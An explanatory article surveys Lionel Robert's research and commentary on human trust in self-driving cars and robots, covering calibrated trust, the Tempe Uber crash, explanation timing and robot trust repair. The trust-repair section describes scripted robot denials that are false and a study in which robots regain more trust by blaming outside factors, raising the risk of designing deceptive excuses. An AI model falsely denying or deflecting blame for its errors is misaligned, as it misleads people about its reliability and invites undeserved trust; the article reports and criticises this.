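# Lionel Robert's public commentary on trustworthy robots, AI and self-driving cars

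## Lionel Robert and the problem of trusting a machine the right amount

Lionel Robert studies how people work with robots, artificial intelligence and self-driving cars, and he explains that research to general audiences. He is a professor of information and robotics at the University of Michigan, according to the School of Information's profile *Lionel Robert*. He also directs the Michigan Autonomous Vehicle Research Intergroup Collaboration (MAVRIC) and spent ten years on active and reserve duty as a US Army transportation officer, according to a second university profile, also titled *Lionel Robert*. He first studied "virtual teams", groups that work together online across time zones and cultures. On the podcast Imaginize.World, he recalled realizing that people would soon collaborate with technology as well as through it, and he moved on to robots and AI.

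Much of his public commentary bears on how far a person should rely on a machine that usually works but sometimes doesn't. His answers appear in several kinds of writing and talk, some of which are better evidence of his views than others. He wrote a few of the pieces himself. In April 2020 he published *Linking self-driving cars to traffic signals might help pedestrians* in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. It appears to be his only article there. *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?* (Robert, 2019) gives a short list of reasons why nobody could yet answer that question. He also wrote *The Future of Pedestrian-Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019), an essay for the computing magazine XRDS.

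Press writers at the University of Michigan have regularly written news stories about his studies. These include the School of Information's *It's easier to trust automated vehicles* (2019), on cars that explain themselves, and *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026), on a study of security robots with the doctoral student Xin Ye. Reporters also ask him for comment. In December 2025, he discussed why AI companies make chatbots sound human, according to the School of Information's *Media mentions*. The quotations in these stories are Robert's own statements, but the sentences around them are usually someone else's and sometimes contain the interesting claim.

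### What the right amount of trust is

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a machine when its failure could harm them. For example, someone who takes their eyes off the road because the car is steering trusts the car. In the experiments Robert draws on, trustworthiness means how able, honest and well-meaning that person judges the machine to be. This judgment is separate from the car's actual reliability, which passenger questionnaires cannot measure.

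Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. A car, for example, may deserve a good deal of trust on a dry highway and very little in a snowstorm. Overtrust is relying on the machine more than its performance warrants, and undertrust is relying on it less.

Two crashes are examples of drivers overtrusting automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, discussed them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). One happened in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and the other in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Both cars could keep control and react to slowing traffic, but only under a driver's constant supervision. In both cases the NTSB listed the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation among the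 probable causes.

A simulator study that US Army personnel commissioned from Robert offers a possible example of undertrust. The Army hoped that a self-driving vehicle would free a lone soldier for other work, such as watching for the enemy. Robert said in the School of Information's *To trust or not to trust?* (2017) that the drivers were at first uncomfortable letting the car drive, worried about what it was doing and neglected their other tasks. He did not call this undertrust, and the label fits only if the simulated car was driving well enough to be left alone. Either way, the drivers got little benefit from the automation.

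Of these terms, "trust" is the one Robert uses with the public, and he has explained it in two ways. In the 2017 story he tied it to expectations: "I expect you to do something. If you do it, I trust you." On Imaginize.World he spoke of trusting technology "in a sense of relying on it, depending on it", which is close to the research definition. "Calibrated trust", "overtrust" and "undertrust" are research terms, and he uses none of them in the Conversation article or in either 2019 essay.

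The School of Information's *Yang and Robert* (2022) relayed an article by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on how to make pedestrians feel safe, "but not too safe", around driverless vehicles. That phrase is the closest that coverage of Robert's work comes to calibrated trust, but it isn't his. In the item, he says only that pedestrians in his team's research trusted cars with a slower, more defensive driving style. This finding shows what raises trust, but not whether the higher trust was the right amount.

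His account of trust as met expectations has the same gap. It explains well enough how trust grows and why it drops after a surprise. But on this account, a driver who expects the car to handle everything and has had ten uneventful trips will trust it fully, and may still be badly wrong about the eleventh. To judge whether trust is calibrated, one has to compare the driver's expectation with the machine's real limits, which the driver may never have run into.

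### How much of the driving the car does

Those limits depend first on how much of the driving the machine does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels, which Robert explained in his 2019 safety essay in terms of the human's responsibility. At level 0 the human does all the driving. He skipped level 1, which covers a single driving aid such as cruise control that adjusts to the car in front. A level 2 vehicle does some of the driving under constant supervision. At level 3 the driver can supervise much less but must still step in when needed. Level 4 vehicles have no driver and work only under certain conditions, such as on highways in good weather. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere at any time.

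"Automated vehicle", or AV, is a loose term that can cover any vehicle doing some or all of its own driving, and Robert saw that this causes problems. He placed Tesla's Autopilot somewhere between levels 2 and 3 and considered it more an advanced driving aid than an AV. That choice affects which crashes count when people ask whether AVs are safer than human drivers.

The top of the scale is less hypothetical now than when Robert wrote. In 2019 the NTSB stated that every production vehicle on public roads still needed a human to monitor it or be ready to take over. In August 2026 Wei Peng, who studies public opinion on driverless vehicles at Washington State University, told Ask Dr. Universe (2026), a science column for children, that people in San Francisco can use a driverless car much like a taxi. That service fits Robert's description of level 4.

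The right amount of trust depends on the car's level of automation. A driver who looks at a phone for half a minute in a level 2 car is trusting it too much. Passengers in a level 4 taxi normally do the same on the streets it is designed for, and a rider who nervously watches every junction gains nothing by it.

### Driving as a social activity

The levels describe how a car and the person inside it divide the driving, but Robert has been at least as interested in the people outside. In the XRDS essay, Robert pointed out that pedestrians never chose to deal with an AV and are less likely to know how it behaves, yet they have to decide whether to step in front of it.

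His main claim about their situation is that driving is a social activity. In *Road Bots*, he told Clemson World, his old university's magazine, that engineers first expected automated driving to be easy because driving has laws and fixed lines and seemed well suited to an algorithm. "But it turns out that driving is an incredibly social activity," he said. "No one follows the law when they drive."

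There is a sensible argument behind the last sentence, though it is false if taken literally. Drivers and pedestrians coordinate partly through signals that aren't in any traffic code. A person about to cross looks at the driver's eyes to check that the driver has seen them, and a wave or a nod may settle who goes first. Both sides can read these signals because they share what Robert calls common ground. Most drivers have been pedestrians, and most pedestrians have at least ridden in a car, so each can guess what the other will do next. An automated car has no such experience, and people find it harder to predict because it does not always drive as a person would.

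When the car's software interprets a pedestrian's movement and the car slows, the pedestrian reacts to the slowing, and the software must then interpret that reaction. Several cars and pedestrians may be doing this at once. Local customs add to the difficulty because they vary between cities. Robert gives the examples of New York, Shanghai and New Delhi, with smaller differences between New York and Boston. A car that behaves predictably in one city may therefore confuse people in another.

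X. Jessie Yang, a Michigan colleague, made the same observation in Michigan Public's *Driverless cars can't just be safe, they also need to be nice* (2019), saying that eye contact and waving disappear along with the driver. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* likewise treats walking and driving as social interactions whose customs only residents know, and warns of a "game of chicken" between people and driverless cars.

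Robert's own experiment limits the claim. In The Conversation, he reported that people on a virtual-reality street crossed less readily in front of an aggressively driven car, but only where there was no traffic light. Where there was one, they watched the light and usually crossed however the car was driven. A clear public rule can apparently remove much of the need for the glances and gestures people rely on elsewhere. Those social cues should matter most where people cross without a signal, as at the site of the crash that brought Robert to reporters' attention.

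### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. Two days later Robert appeared on Michigan Public's radio segment *What does the first pedestrian fatality mean for self-driving cars?* (2018), whose topics included how cities should tell residents about such tests and the history of public fear of new technology. In *Self-driving fatality*, a University of Michigan statement for reporters, he made his argument about how drivers and pedestrians anticipate each other and added that researchers were "still struggling" to teach a vehicle to interpret pedestrians' intentions.

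Robert made his most pointed comment in Clemson World: "We have to be careful to not oversell the technology." He also stressed that several factors contributed to the death. According to the article, he confirmed that the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, should have been able to detect a moving person and respond. The article paraphrases him on this point, so it is hard to know exactly what he claimed.

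The NTSB's investigation, finished in November 2019, found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and that the software classified her as a vehicle. The lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds as an unknown object. The classification then alternated between vehicle and unknown object, and later changed to bicycle, but it was never pedestrian. At each change the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay put or move along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking to guard against false alarms, and had ruled out hard braking that could soften a crash but not prevent it. The car had logged no sensor failure and was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

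The remark about lidar is therefore right about detection but misleading about response. The sensor worked, but the software's reading of the data, the rules for braking, and the human backup all failed. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Robert's insistence that several factors were involved holds up well.

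His other explanation, he told the magazine, was that a vehicle of a ton or two "cannot stop on a dime". That is true, but it does not fit this case. The NTSB calculated that this vehicle could have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, which takes roughly 70 feet of road, and the radar had detected Herzberg at five times that distance.

The crash only partly supports his social account of driving. Uber's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people doing so. This is close to a pure case of engineers assuming that people follow the rules. But a driver didn't need eye contact or a fine sense of local custom to avoid hitting Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds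 to see her and start to react.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down at the phone. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a machine that rarely fails pay less attention. Complacency is the closest thing to overtrust in this case, but investigators inferred it from where she looked, and a bored employee may break the rules without any firm belief about the car.

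Robert's warning against overselling is good advice for the public, who know these cars mainly from what companies and journalists tell them. It would have done little for this operator. The NTSB found that she had been trained and understood how the system worked. It also cited research showing that people get worse at catching a machine's failures as those failures become rarer, so she might have been even less attentive in a more reliable test car.

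## What a self-driving car should tell passengers and pedestrians

Much of Robert's research concerns what a self-driving car can tell its passengers once it is moving, and how it can show pedestrians what it is about to do.

### Explaining before the car acts

Robert's main claim about passengers is that explanations promote trust, but "only if they are given before the car takes actions", as he said in the University of Michigan School of Information's *It's easier to trust automated vehicles* (2019).

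The claim rests on a simulator experiment that he ran with six colleagues, reported in *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019). They seated 32 people, with an average age of 27, in a stationary Nissan sedan facing screens that showed the road. The simulated car was a level 4 vehicle that did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each one the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing its route or pulling over for a police car. On one drive it gave no explanation. On the other three, a male voice either explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or explained it and then asked for permission.

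Robert gives the example of a crash ahead that has stopped traffic. If the car leaves the highway without explanation, the passenger has to work out why and may wonder whether the navigation has failed. If the explanation comes late, the car is already on the exit ramp when it reports the blocked road. An early explanation comes seven seconds before the turn, which at 60 mph is a little over 600 feet, enough for the passenger to look up, see the brake lights and expect the exit. If the car asks permission to exit and the passenger refuses, it continues toward the jam.

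After each drive, the participants rated the car on seven-point scales for qualities such as competence, predictability and dependability. They also rated how much they liked it, how anxious they felt and how hard they had to work. At the end, they ranked the four drives by trust. Most of the trust items measured how trustworthy participants judged the car to be. The experiment could not show whether people would rely on the car, because they had no way to take the wheel.

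Trust ratings were significantly higher when the car gave its explanation first than on each of the other three drives. People also liked this car more than the silent one. Late explanations did no better than silence. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives, which surprised Robert because he had expected people who trusted the car to be calmer.

The results for the car that asked permission complicate Robert's "only if", because explaining early was not enough to get a high rating. This car also explained its actions in advance, but participants gave it lower trust ratings than the car that explained and then acted without asking, and judged it less intelligent. When they ranked the drives, however, the two cars did about equally well. Du and colleagues suggest that participants' own idea of trust may have differed from the questionnaire's.

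The four drives also contained different events, which weakens the design. On the late-explanation drive, the car changed lanes to get around an abruptly stopped truck. On the early-explanation drive, it slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided heavy traffic and stopped for a police car. The truck may have unsettled people regardless of the explanation, so some of the difference that Robert attributes to timing could come from the events. Earlier experiments make his interpretation more plausible. According to Du and colleagues, explanations before an action had generally made drivers trust or like a car more, while an experiment in which requests for the driver to take over were explained afterward found no gain in trust.

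Robert explains the result with his idea of trust as met expectations. He says someone running late for a two o'clock appointment may even gain trust by phoning ahead. This analogy goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the latecomer has broken a promise, while the simulated car never failed at anything.

Robert acknowledged that explaining actions in advance will depend on better information about roads and traffic, and a car that brakes for a child running into the street won't have seven seconds to explain itself first. *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a harder case, in which future cars may block the driver's control or take it away in immediate danger. The car will often have to explain such an action during or after it. Explanations may still be worth giving then, because in the experiment on takeover requests they improved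 drivers' understanding of the system, though they did not raise trust.

### Warnings about the road ahead

A second study, *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), simulated a car that could hold its lane and speed on a 70 mph highway and brake in an emergency, but could not steer around a stopped vehicle. Thirty drivers had to do that themselves while picking out the letter Q from a field of Os on a touchscreen. Each correct pick earned a point. Drivers lost fifteen points for coming within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and twenty-five for a crash or a last-second automatic stop. The highest scorers won cash, which gave drivers a reason to look away from the road, but not for too long.

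Each participant drove three sessions and met four stopped vehicles in each, two or three of them in their own lane. In one session the car gave no warning. In another, a voice said "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. In the remaining session, the voice said the same words 1.5 seconds earlier, then added either "Take control now" or "No action needed".

The average trust score was 27.8 with no message, 30.6 with the short one and 31.3 with the full one. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. Drivers looked at the road 18% of the time when the car was silent and about 12% of the time when it spoke.

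The full message did not raise drivers' reported trust above the short one, and neither message by itself improved scores on the letter task. Drivers who trusted the car more did better on the task, but only when they had the full message. Newman oversimplifies this in *Building trust between driverless car and driver*, a university news story, by reporting that more information brought more trust and better performance on the task. Robert's quotation in the story, which credits the "pairing" of trust with a system that keeps the driver aware of the situation, is closer to the data. The link between trust and performance is still a correlation, because the researchers could assign messages to drivers but not levels of trust. Drivers who were doing well at finding Qs may have come to trust the car more as a result.

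Petersen and colleagues also treated a late takeover as a sign of trust. Drivers who heard the full message changed lanes about 280 feet from the stopped vehicle, compared with about 425 feet for those who heard the short one. But drivers who heard no message changed lanes at about 320 feet, which was not significantly different from the full-message figure, and messages can hardly have built their trust. Petersen and colleagues concede that for some people the wait may have had little to do with trust. Waiting until 280 feet also left little room before the penalty line and less than three seconds before a collision.

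### More trust or better-matched trust

Trust rose in both experiments, but neither shows that it reached the right level. The cars made no driving errors and all their messages were true, so the extra trust may well have been deserved. But a pleasant voice and well-timed messages might raise trust just as much in a car that drives badly. Du and colleagues also told participants beforehand that their car could handle every situation as well as an average human driver.

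To test calibration, researchers have to vary how well the car performs and see whether trust changes with it. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) did this with systems that were right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time and drivers who initially trusted too much or too little. Robert's group took a similar approach in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (2020), in which Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues gave drivers a simulated car that sometimes missed obstacles or warned of ones that weren't there.

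Du and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Jeamin Koo and others that compared messages telling drivers why a car acted, how it acted, or both. Drivers felt best about the car when they heard only why it acted. They drove most safely when they heard both, and least safely when they heard only how it acted. A designer who chose the message based on how drivers felt would not have picked the safest one.

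One message from the lower-rated car that asked permission was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which meant the car could not read the road. A passenger who trusts the car a little less at that moment is arguably responding correctly. Admitting limits doesn't necessarily reduce overall trust, though. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a simulator study in which 56 drivers came to trust an automated system more after learning both its strengths and its limitations. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, cites research finding that drivers also adjust quickly when a car clearly demonstrates what it can't do.

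### A car that estimates its driver's trust

Hebert Azevedo-Sa, a doctoral student who worked with Robert, tried to have the car calibrate its driver's trust. *Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2020) proposes a level 3 car that detects when its driver trusts it too much or too little and changes its messages accordingly. This is one half of the approach in his doctoral dissertation, *Improving Collaboration Between Drivers and Automated Vehicles with Trust Processing Methods*, which combines a method for estimating trust with a method for influencing it.

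The car can't keep handing the driver a questionnaire, so it has to infer trust from behavior. The Michigan estimation method uses the share of time the driver leaves the automation switched on, the share of time the driver looks at a second task, and the driver's score on that task. The car also records whether each warning was correct, a false alarm or a miss. After each of these events, a mathematical model predicts where trust now stands on a scale from 0 to 100. A Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a quantity that sensors cannot measure directly, then corrects the prediction. In simplified form:

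*new estimate = predicted trust + K × (observed behavior − behavior expected at that level of trust)*

The weight K is larger when behavior is a more reliable guide to trust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trust estimate is 70 and the car gives a false alarm. The model lowers its prediction to 62. If the driver then spends less time on the second task than people with a trust level of 62 usually do, the filter lowers the estimate again, perhaps to 58. To fit the model, the researchers needed to know people's actual trust, so they collected reports from 80 people in a simulator.

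The system must then compare the estimate with the trust the situation warrants. If the estimate is too low, the car encourages the driver, and if it is too high, the car warns them. It then observes how the driver responds and updates the estimate. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues report that this method raised trust in drivers who had too little, lowered it in drivers who had too much, and cut the average duration of a mismatch by about 40%.

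This comes much closer to calibrated trust than a message that only raises trust, but a driver's behavior doesn't reliably show what they believe. Someone who ignores the second task to enjoy the scenery would look distrustful, and the system might give them encouragement they don't need. It might also have classed the Uber operator in Tempe as overtrusting because she kept looking at her phone, though a warning would have been right whatever she believed.

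The car also needs an accurate estimate of how much trust it deserves. Getting one is a more serious difficulty, and better estimates of the driver's trust can't solve it. As in Tempe, software can misread the road without registering a fault, and a system that relies on that software could then reassure the driver while the car is making a mistake.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues for moving away from "unidirectional efforts to increase trust" and toward calibrating it. Measuring trust remains a problem because, as the paper points out, most tools for assessing it depend on the context in which people use them. Robert's collaborators were already working toward calibration in 2020, but in his public remarks about explanations he mostly treats a rise in trust as the good result.

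### Braking as a message to pedestrians

Pedestrians hear none of these messages. In the virtual-reality study behind Robert's 2020 article for The Conversation, they had to tell from the car's braking what it was going to do. Suresh Kumaar Jayaraman and colleagues published the study in 2019 as *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*. In the aggressive mode, the car stopped abruptly at the last possible second. In the gentler mode, it braked earlier, which gave pedestrians time to see that it was going to stop. The late braking lowered trust and made people hesitate where there was no traffic light.

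The team also found that trust correlated strongly with pedestrians' gaze, their distance to collision and the time they spent jaywalking, according to a summary in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020). *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020) cites other studies, at crossings with signals, in which trusting pedestrians stared at vehicles less often and kept less distance from them. Although these habits save effort when a car is going to stop, they are dangerous if it isn't.

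As Robert describes the experiment, even the aggressive car stopped for the pedestrian, though abruptly. On a real street, a car that hasn't started braking may not have detected anyone, so it was arguably reasonable for people to trust the aggressive car less and hesitate in front of it. The 2024 study of pedestrians' perceptions also included virtual cars that did not yield and cars that adjusted to the pedestrian's movements.

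### Signs on cars or links to traffic lights

Many researchers have tried to replace the driver's wave or nod with a display on the car, such as flashing headlights or an LED message board. Robert doubts that this will work, for two reasons. Unless manufacturers agree or governments set a standard, pedestrians would have to learn several systems. Even with a standard, a person at a crosswalk might have to read a separate message on each of three to five approaching cars.

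The evidence supports him for approaching cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) found in an experiment with 19 people that visual signals made no significant difference to whether they crossed in front of an approaching vehicle, probably because they could judge from its movement. Pedestrians can't do that once a car has stopped. Without a signal, most participants kept crossing in front of the waiting car until it started to move. They stopped much earlier when a signal showed that it was about to accelerate. A single standard light meaning "about to move" could therefore be useful, and pedestrians would need much less effort to understand it than a message board.

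His point about several cars applies to braking too. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of people crossing in front of convoys of automated trucks, describes an earlier virtual-reality experiment in Versailles with 60 participants. They were generally slower to cross in front of an automated car. But when one gave way in the near lane, they tended to accept shorter gaps even though ordinary cars were approaching in the far lane. They seem to have taken the car's yielding as a sign that the whole road was safe to cross, although it showed only what that car would do.

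Robert's alternative is to connect self-driving cars to traffic signals over a wireless network. Pedestrians already watch and understand the lights, so they would have nothing new to learn. A connected car could receive a light's status well before its camera could detect the light. The signal might send approaching cars a warning that it is about to turn red. On a slippery road, a car might request a few more seconds of green so that it doesn't have to stop abruptly.

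Linking the car to the traffic light is a reasonable answer to the finding that people trust the light even when the car drives aggressively. This trust could be overtrust, since a walk signal gives a person the right to cross but doesn't make the car stop. Robert would make the car more likely to deserve that trust rather than try to change pedestrians' habits. But the link only gives the car information about the light. It doesn't help the car detect a person, predict where they will go or brake in time. The color of the light also doesn't always determine who goes first. In many places, a turning car has a green light while people are walking across the street it is turning into.

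The article doesn't estimate the proposal's costs. Each signal would need communications equipment and someone to maintain it, and a city would gain little until many of the cars passing through could use the equipment. Cars and signals would also have to share a standard. Robert considers the need for a similar agreement an obstacle for signs, but the obstacle is smaller here because people wouldn't have to learn the standard. He says that engineers and policymakers would need to develop the technology and rules together, and that a system suited to Detroit might not work in Mumbai.

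The network can also fail. A car that loses its connection should be able to manage if its camera can still read the traffic light, as an unconnected car does. Wrong or outdated information is more dangerous because the car might receive "green" when its light is actually red, just as a pedestrian sees the red light and steps out. A safe design would treat the wireless message as early notice, check it against the camera, and slow the car down if the two disagree. Robert mentions research on how to send and prioritize messages, but he doesn't discuss what a car should do when a message is wrong.

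The biggest limitation is that many crossings have no signal, and driving style matters most there. Installing lights wherever people cross is unrealistic. Early braking requires no network or agreement between manufacturers, so it looks like the better general rule, with the wireless link added at busy junctions.

Pedestrians may need less reassurance than Robert's 2020 reference to their "fear of self-driving cars" suggests. *Wait or cross?* also lists a 2022 Australian survey in which 493 people reported more trust in automated vehicles than in human-driven ones, and a greater intention to cross in front of them in risky situations. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, and the people in Versailles hesitated. But if the Australian answers reflect what people would do, a car that brakes early for everyone may also encourage pedestrians to step out in front of the next one.

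## How robots should answer for their mistakes and decisions

Unlike the simulated cars that explained themselves to passengers, the warehouse robots in Robert's experiments make a mistake. The robot picks up the wrong box, the person working with it trusts it less, and the robot says something to win the trust back. Researchers call the mistake a trust violation and the attempt to make up for it trust repair. Robert did this work with Connor Esterwood, his doctoral student until 2025 and now an assistant professor at Wayne State University. Many of the remarks in news stories about it are Esterwood's.

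### Four ways to respond to an error

People commonly use four strategies to repair trust with each other, and researchers have had robots try all four. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) links each strategy to a process that might make it work. The sample sentences below come from *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2021), a news story about one of the experiments.

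| Repair | What the warehouse robot said | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | Forgiving: regret leads the person to excuse the error |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | Misinforming: the person blames something else |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | Informing: the person understands what happened |
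| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | Forgetting: attention moves from the error to future work |

These processes are hypotheses, and in 2023 Esterwood was still planning to test them. The robot's sentences are also weak examples of their kind. In its explanation, the robot admits that the serial number was wrong but doesn't say how the mistake happened or whether it is likely to happen again. Its denial is false and its promise is empty, because the researchers had programmed it to pick some wrong boxes.

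### What the repairs achieved

Esterwood built a virtual warehouse for this research. A participant and a robot have to put ten boxes on a conveyor belt. The robot picks a box and presents it to the participant, who checks its serial number against a display to decide whether it is the right one. The team gains a point for processing a correct box and loses one for an incorrect box. Participants can see the score and the time, so they notice how the robot's mistakes hurt their performance.

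A nine-item questionnaire at the end measures how trustworthy the robot seemed, based on its ability, integrity (honesty and keeping to principles) and benevolence (concern for the other person). A separate three-item questionnaire measures trust.

Esterwood and Robert's *Do You Still Trust Me?*, the 2021 experiment, reports preliminary results from the first 164 participants. Each worked with either a humanlike or a mechanical-looking robot and heard one of the four repairs, an average of about twenty people in each of the eight groups. Explanations raised perceived integrity the most, whichever robot gave them. Promises earned higher ratings than apologies for both integrity and benevolence, and apologies higher ratings than denials.

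The effect of the robot's appearance was more mixed than the university's story suggests. According to the story, looking humanlike made explanations better at restoring perceived integrity, and made apologies, denials and explanations better at restoring perceived benevolence. According to Esterwood's summary, people also saw less integrity in the humanlike robot when it apologized, denied the error or made a promise, and less benevolence when it made a promise. The two accounts are compatible, and together they imply that a human appearance helped in four of eight comparisons and hurt in the other four, though with groups this small some of the pattern could be chance. Robert says in the story only that effectiveness "can depend on how human the robot appears", which is fair.

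This experiment can rank the four repairs, but it can't show that any of them restored trust. Every robot offered one of the repairs, so there was no comparison with a robot that offered none, and participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once.

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) examined repeated errors by a robot. After three errors, no apology, explanation, promise or denial had fully restored participants' view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective, and the other three worked about equally well.

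Robert summed this up in a University of Michigan news release, which the World Economic Forum (2023) also carried: "after three violations and repairs, trust cannot be fully restored". He was right to call this "a possible limit", because participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would have fully forgiven one mistake or two. The release also presents his remark as an answer to what the findings mean for trust between people, which an experiment with a robot can't settle.

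Another experiment, Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude*, assigned each of 100 people to one of the four repairs and followed their trust over three errors, according to the abstract in the research archive CPS-VO. Esterwood reports that the repairs significantly affected trust only after the second error, and he doesn't know why. Perhaps people excuse one wrong box without needing an apology, and stop listening after three. People's general attitude toward robots significantly affected only how well promises worked.

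In 2025 Esterwood and Robert published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covered 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair with no repair, which the 2021 experiment did not do. Repair had a statistically significant but small effect. In an interview with Hindi (2025), *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and concluded that researchers needed to "pivot". That conclusion is his, but the abstract of the paper he wrote with Robert also calls the overall impact marginal.

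The three pieces of work disagree mainly about promises. Promises were more effective than apologies in the 2021 work and about as effective in the "Three strikes" experiment, but the meta-analysis found apologies and explanations the most effective. Explanations did well in all three. Denials have the weakest record. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, an independent laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, also found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whether the robot had seemed incompetent or dishonest.

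### When the robot has not improved

In 2021 Robert publicly advised developing ways to repair trust, since robots will inevitably make mistakes. He added that some repairs suit some robots better than others. When the "Three strikes" results came out, he warned that if repair fails, people may work around a robot they no longer trust and do their own jobs worse as a result, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. He said they could then be fired for poor performance or for not complying.

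The warehouse experiments didn't test this warning, since the robot did the picking and participants had no obvious way to fetch the boxes themselves. The warning is plausible, but the right response to it depends on how good the robot is. If the robot has improved, a worker who avoids it is trusting it too little. Esterwood made a similar point when he said that such a robot may never get the chance to do better. If the robot still picks the wrong boxes, the worker is right to go around it, and an employer who fires them for noncompliance is punishing good judgment.

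Repairing trust can be dangerous, because a good apology could restore trust in a robot that is no better than before. Something close to this happened in the warehouse experiments. The robot's errors were scripted, so when people rated one repair higher than another, they were judging the wording.

Choosing a robot's explanations by how much trust they restore makes this problem worse. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot didn't follow a person's directions. The robot recovered the most trust when it blamed outside factors and the least when it blamed its own integrity. A designer who relied on these results would have the robot blame outside factors even when they weren't the cause.

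Robert's group comes closest to an answer in the 2023 release, where Esterwood said that robots should be sure they have mastered a new task before they try to repair trust, or they may lose that trust for good. His stated concern is the loss of trust, not the harm that undeserved trust could do. But a company that followed his advice would also avoid much of that harm, because its robot would ask for renewed trust only once it could do the job. The company would need to check this with a performance test.

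The meta-analysis makes the objection less pressing, because repairs that barely raise trust are unlikely to cause much overtrust. But people may trust a faulty robot too much anyway. In a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into simulated mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. This shows that admitting an error isn't enough to make people cautious, but not that the admissions caused participants to follow the robot.

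In *AI Apology*, a review of the research, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) argue that an apology can also give people information that helps them match their trust to what a system can do. They list twelve components of an effective apology, including taking responsibility, explaining the behavior, resolving to change and following through. "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" has very few of these. The robot could give a better apology by saying that it had misread a torn label and that the worker should check any others. The worker could then trust it less with torn labels and as much as before with clean ones. This would be a more useful way to repair trust, even if an overall trust score did not rise.

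It would be better still for the robot to avoid the error. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a system that checks the assumptions behind an instruction before the robot acts on it. For instance, if someone tells a robot to put out a fire with water, the robot should first find out whether the fire involves electricity. The system gave the expected results in ten everyday test cases. These tests measured how well it identified mismatched assumptions, but not whether people would trust the robot more.

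### Refusals and rules

A robot can also lose trust by making a defensible decision that someone dislikes. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, study the distinction between errors and such choices for both human and robot partners. Esterwood and Robert (2022) had noted that nobody had explicitly examined violations of benevolence, such as a robot undermining one teammate to serve another.

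Webb and colleagues tested something close to that example. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire because it was helping someone leave the building, though the player couldn't see this happening. Half the participants got the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups, the robot was available again after 30 seconds.

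On a ten-point scale, average trust at first fell by similar amounts with the explanation (from 8.0 to 4.7) and without it (from 8.1 to 4.3). By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.9 among those who heard the explanation but only to 6.2 among the others. The recovery with the explanation was much better than the warehouse studies would suggest, because the robot had made a reasonable choice, explained it truthfully, and then gone back to helping. Webb and colleagues also suggest that the repeated errors in the "Three strikes" experiment may have left no time for trust to recover.

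Participants also filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the game, and its results gave weaker support. Scores fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two drops were almost the same size. "I'm busy" is also a curt thing to say to someone facing a fire, so part of the explanation's advantage may have come from politeness.

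Security robots have to justify their decisions to people who may not want to obey them. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, Xin Ye and Robert found in *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) that clear explanations and consistent enforcement of rules increase trust in a robot with authority over people. The paper studies interactional fairness, which is how the robot treats people, and distributive fairness, which is whether the outcomes are fair.

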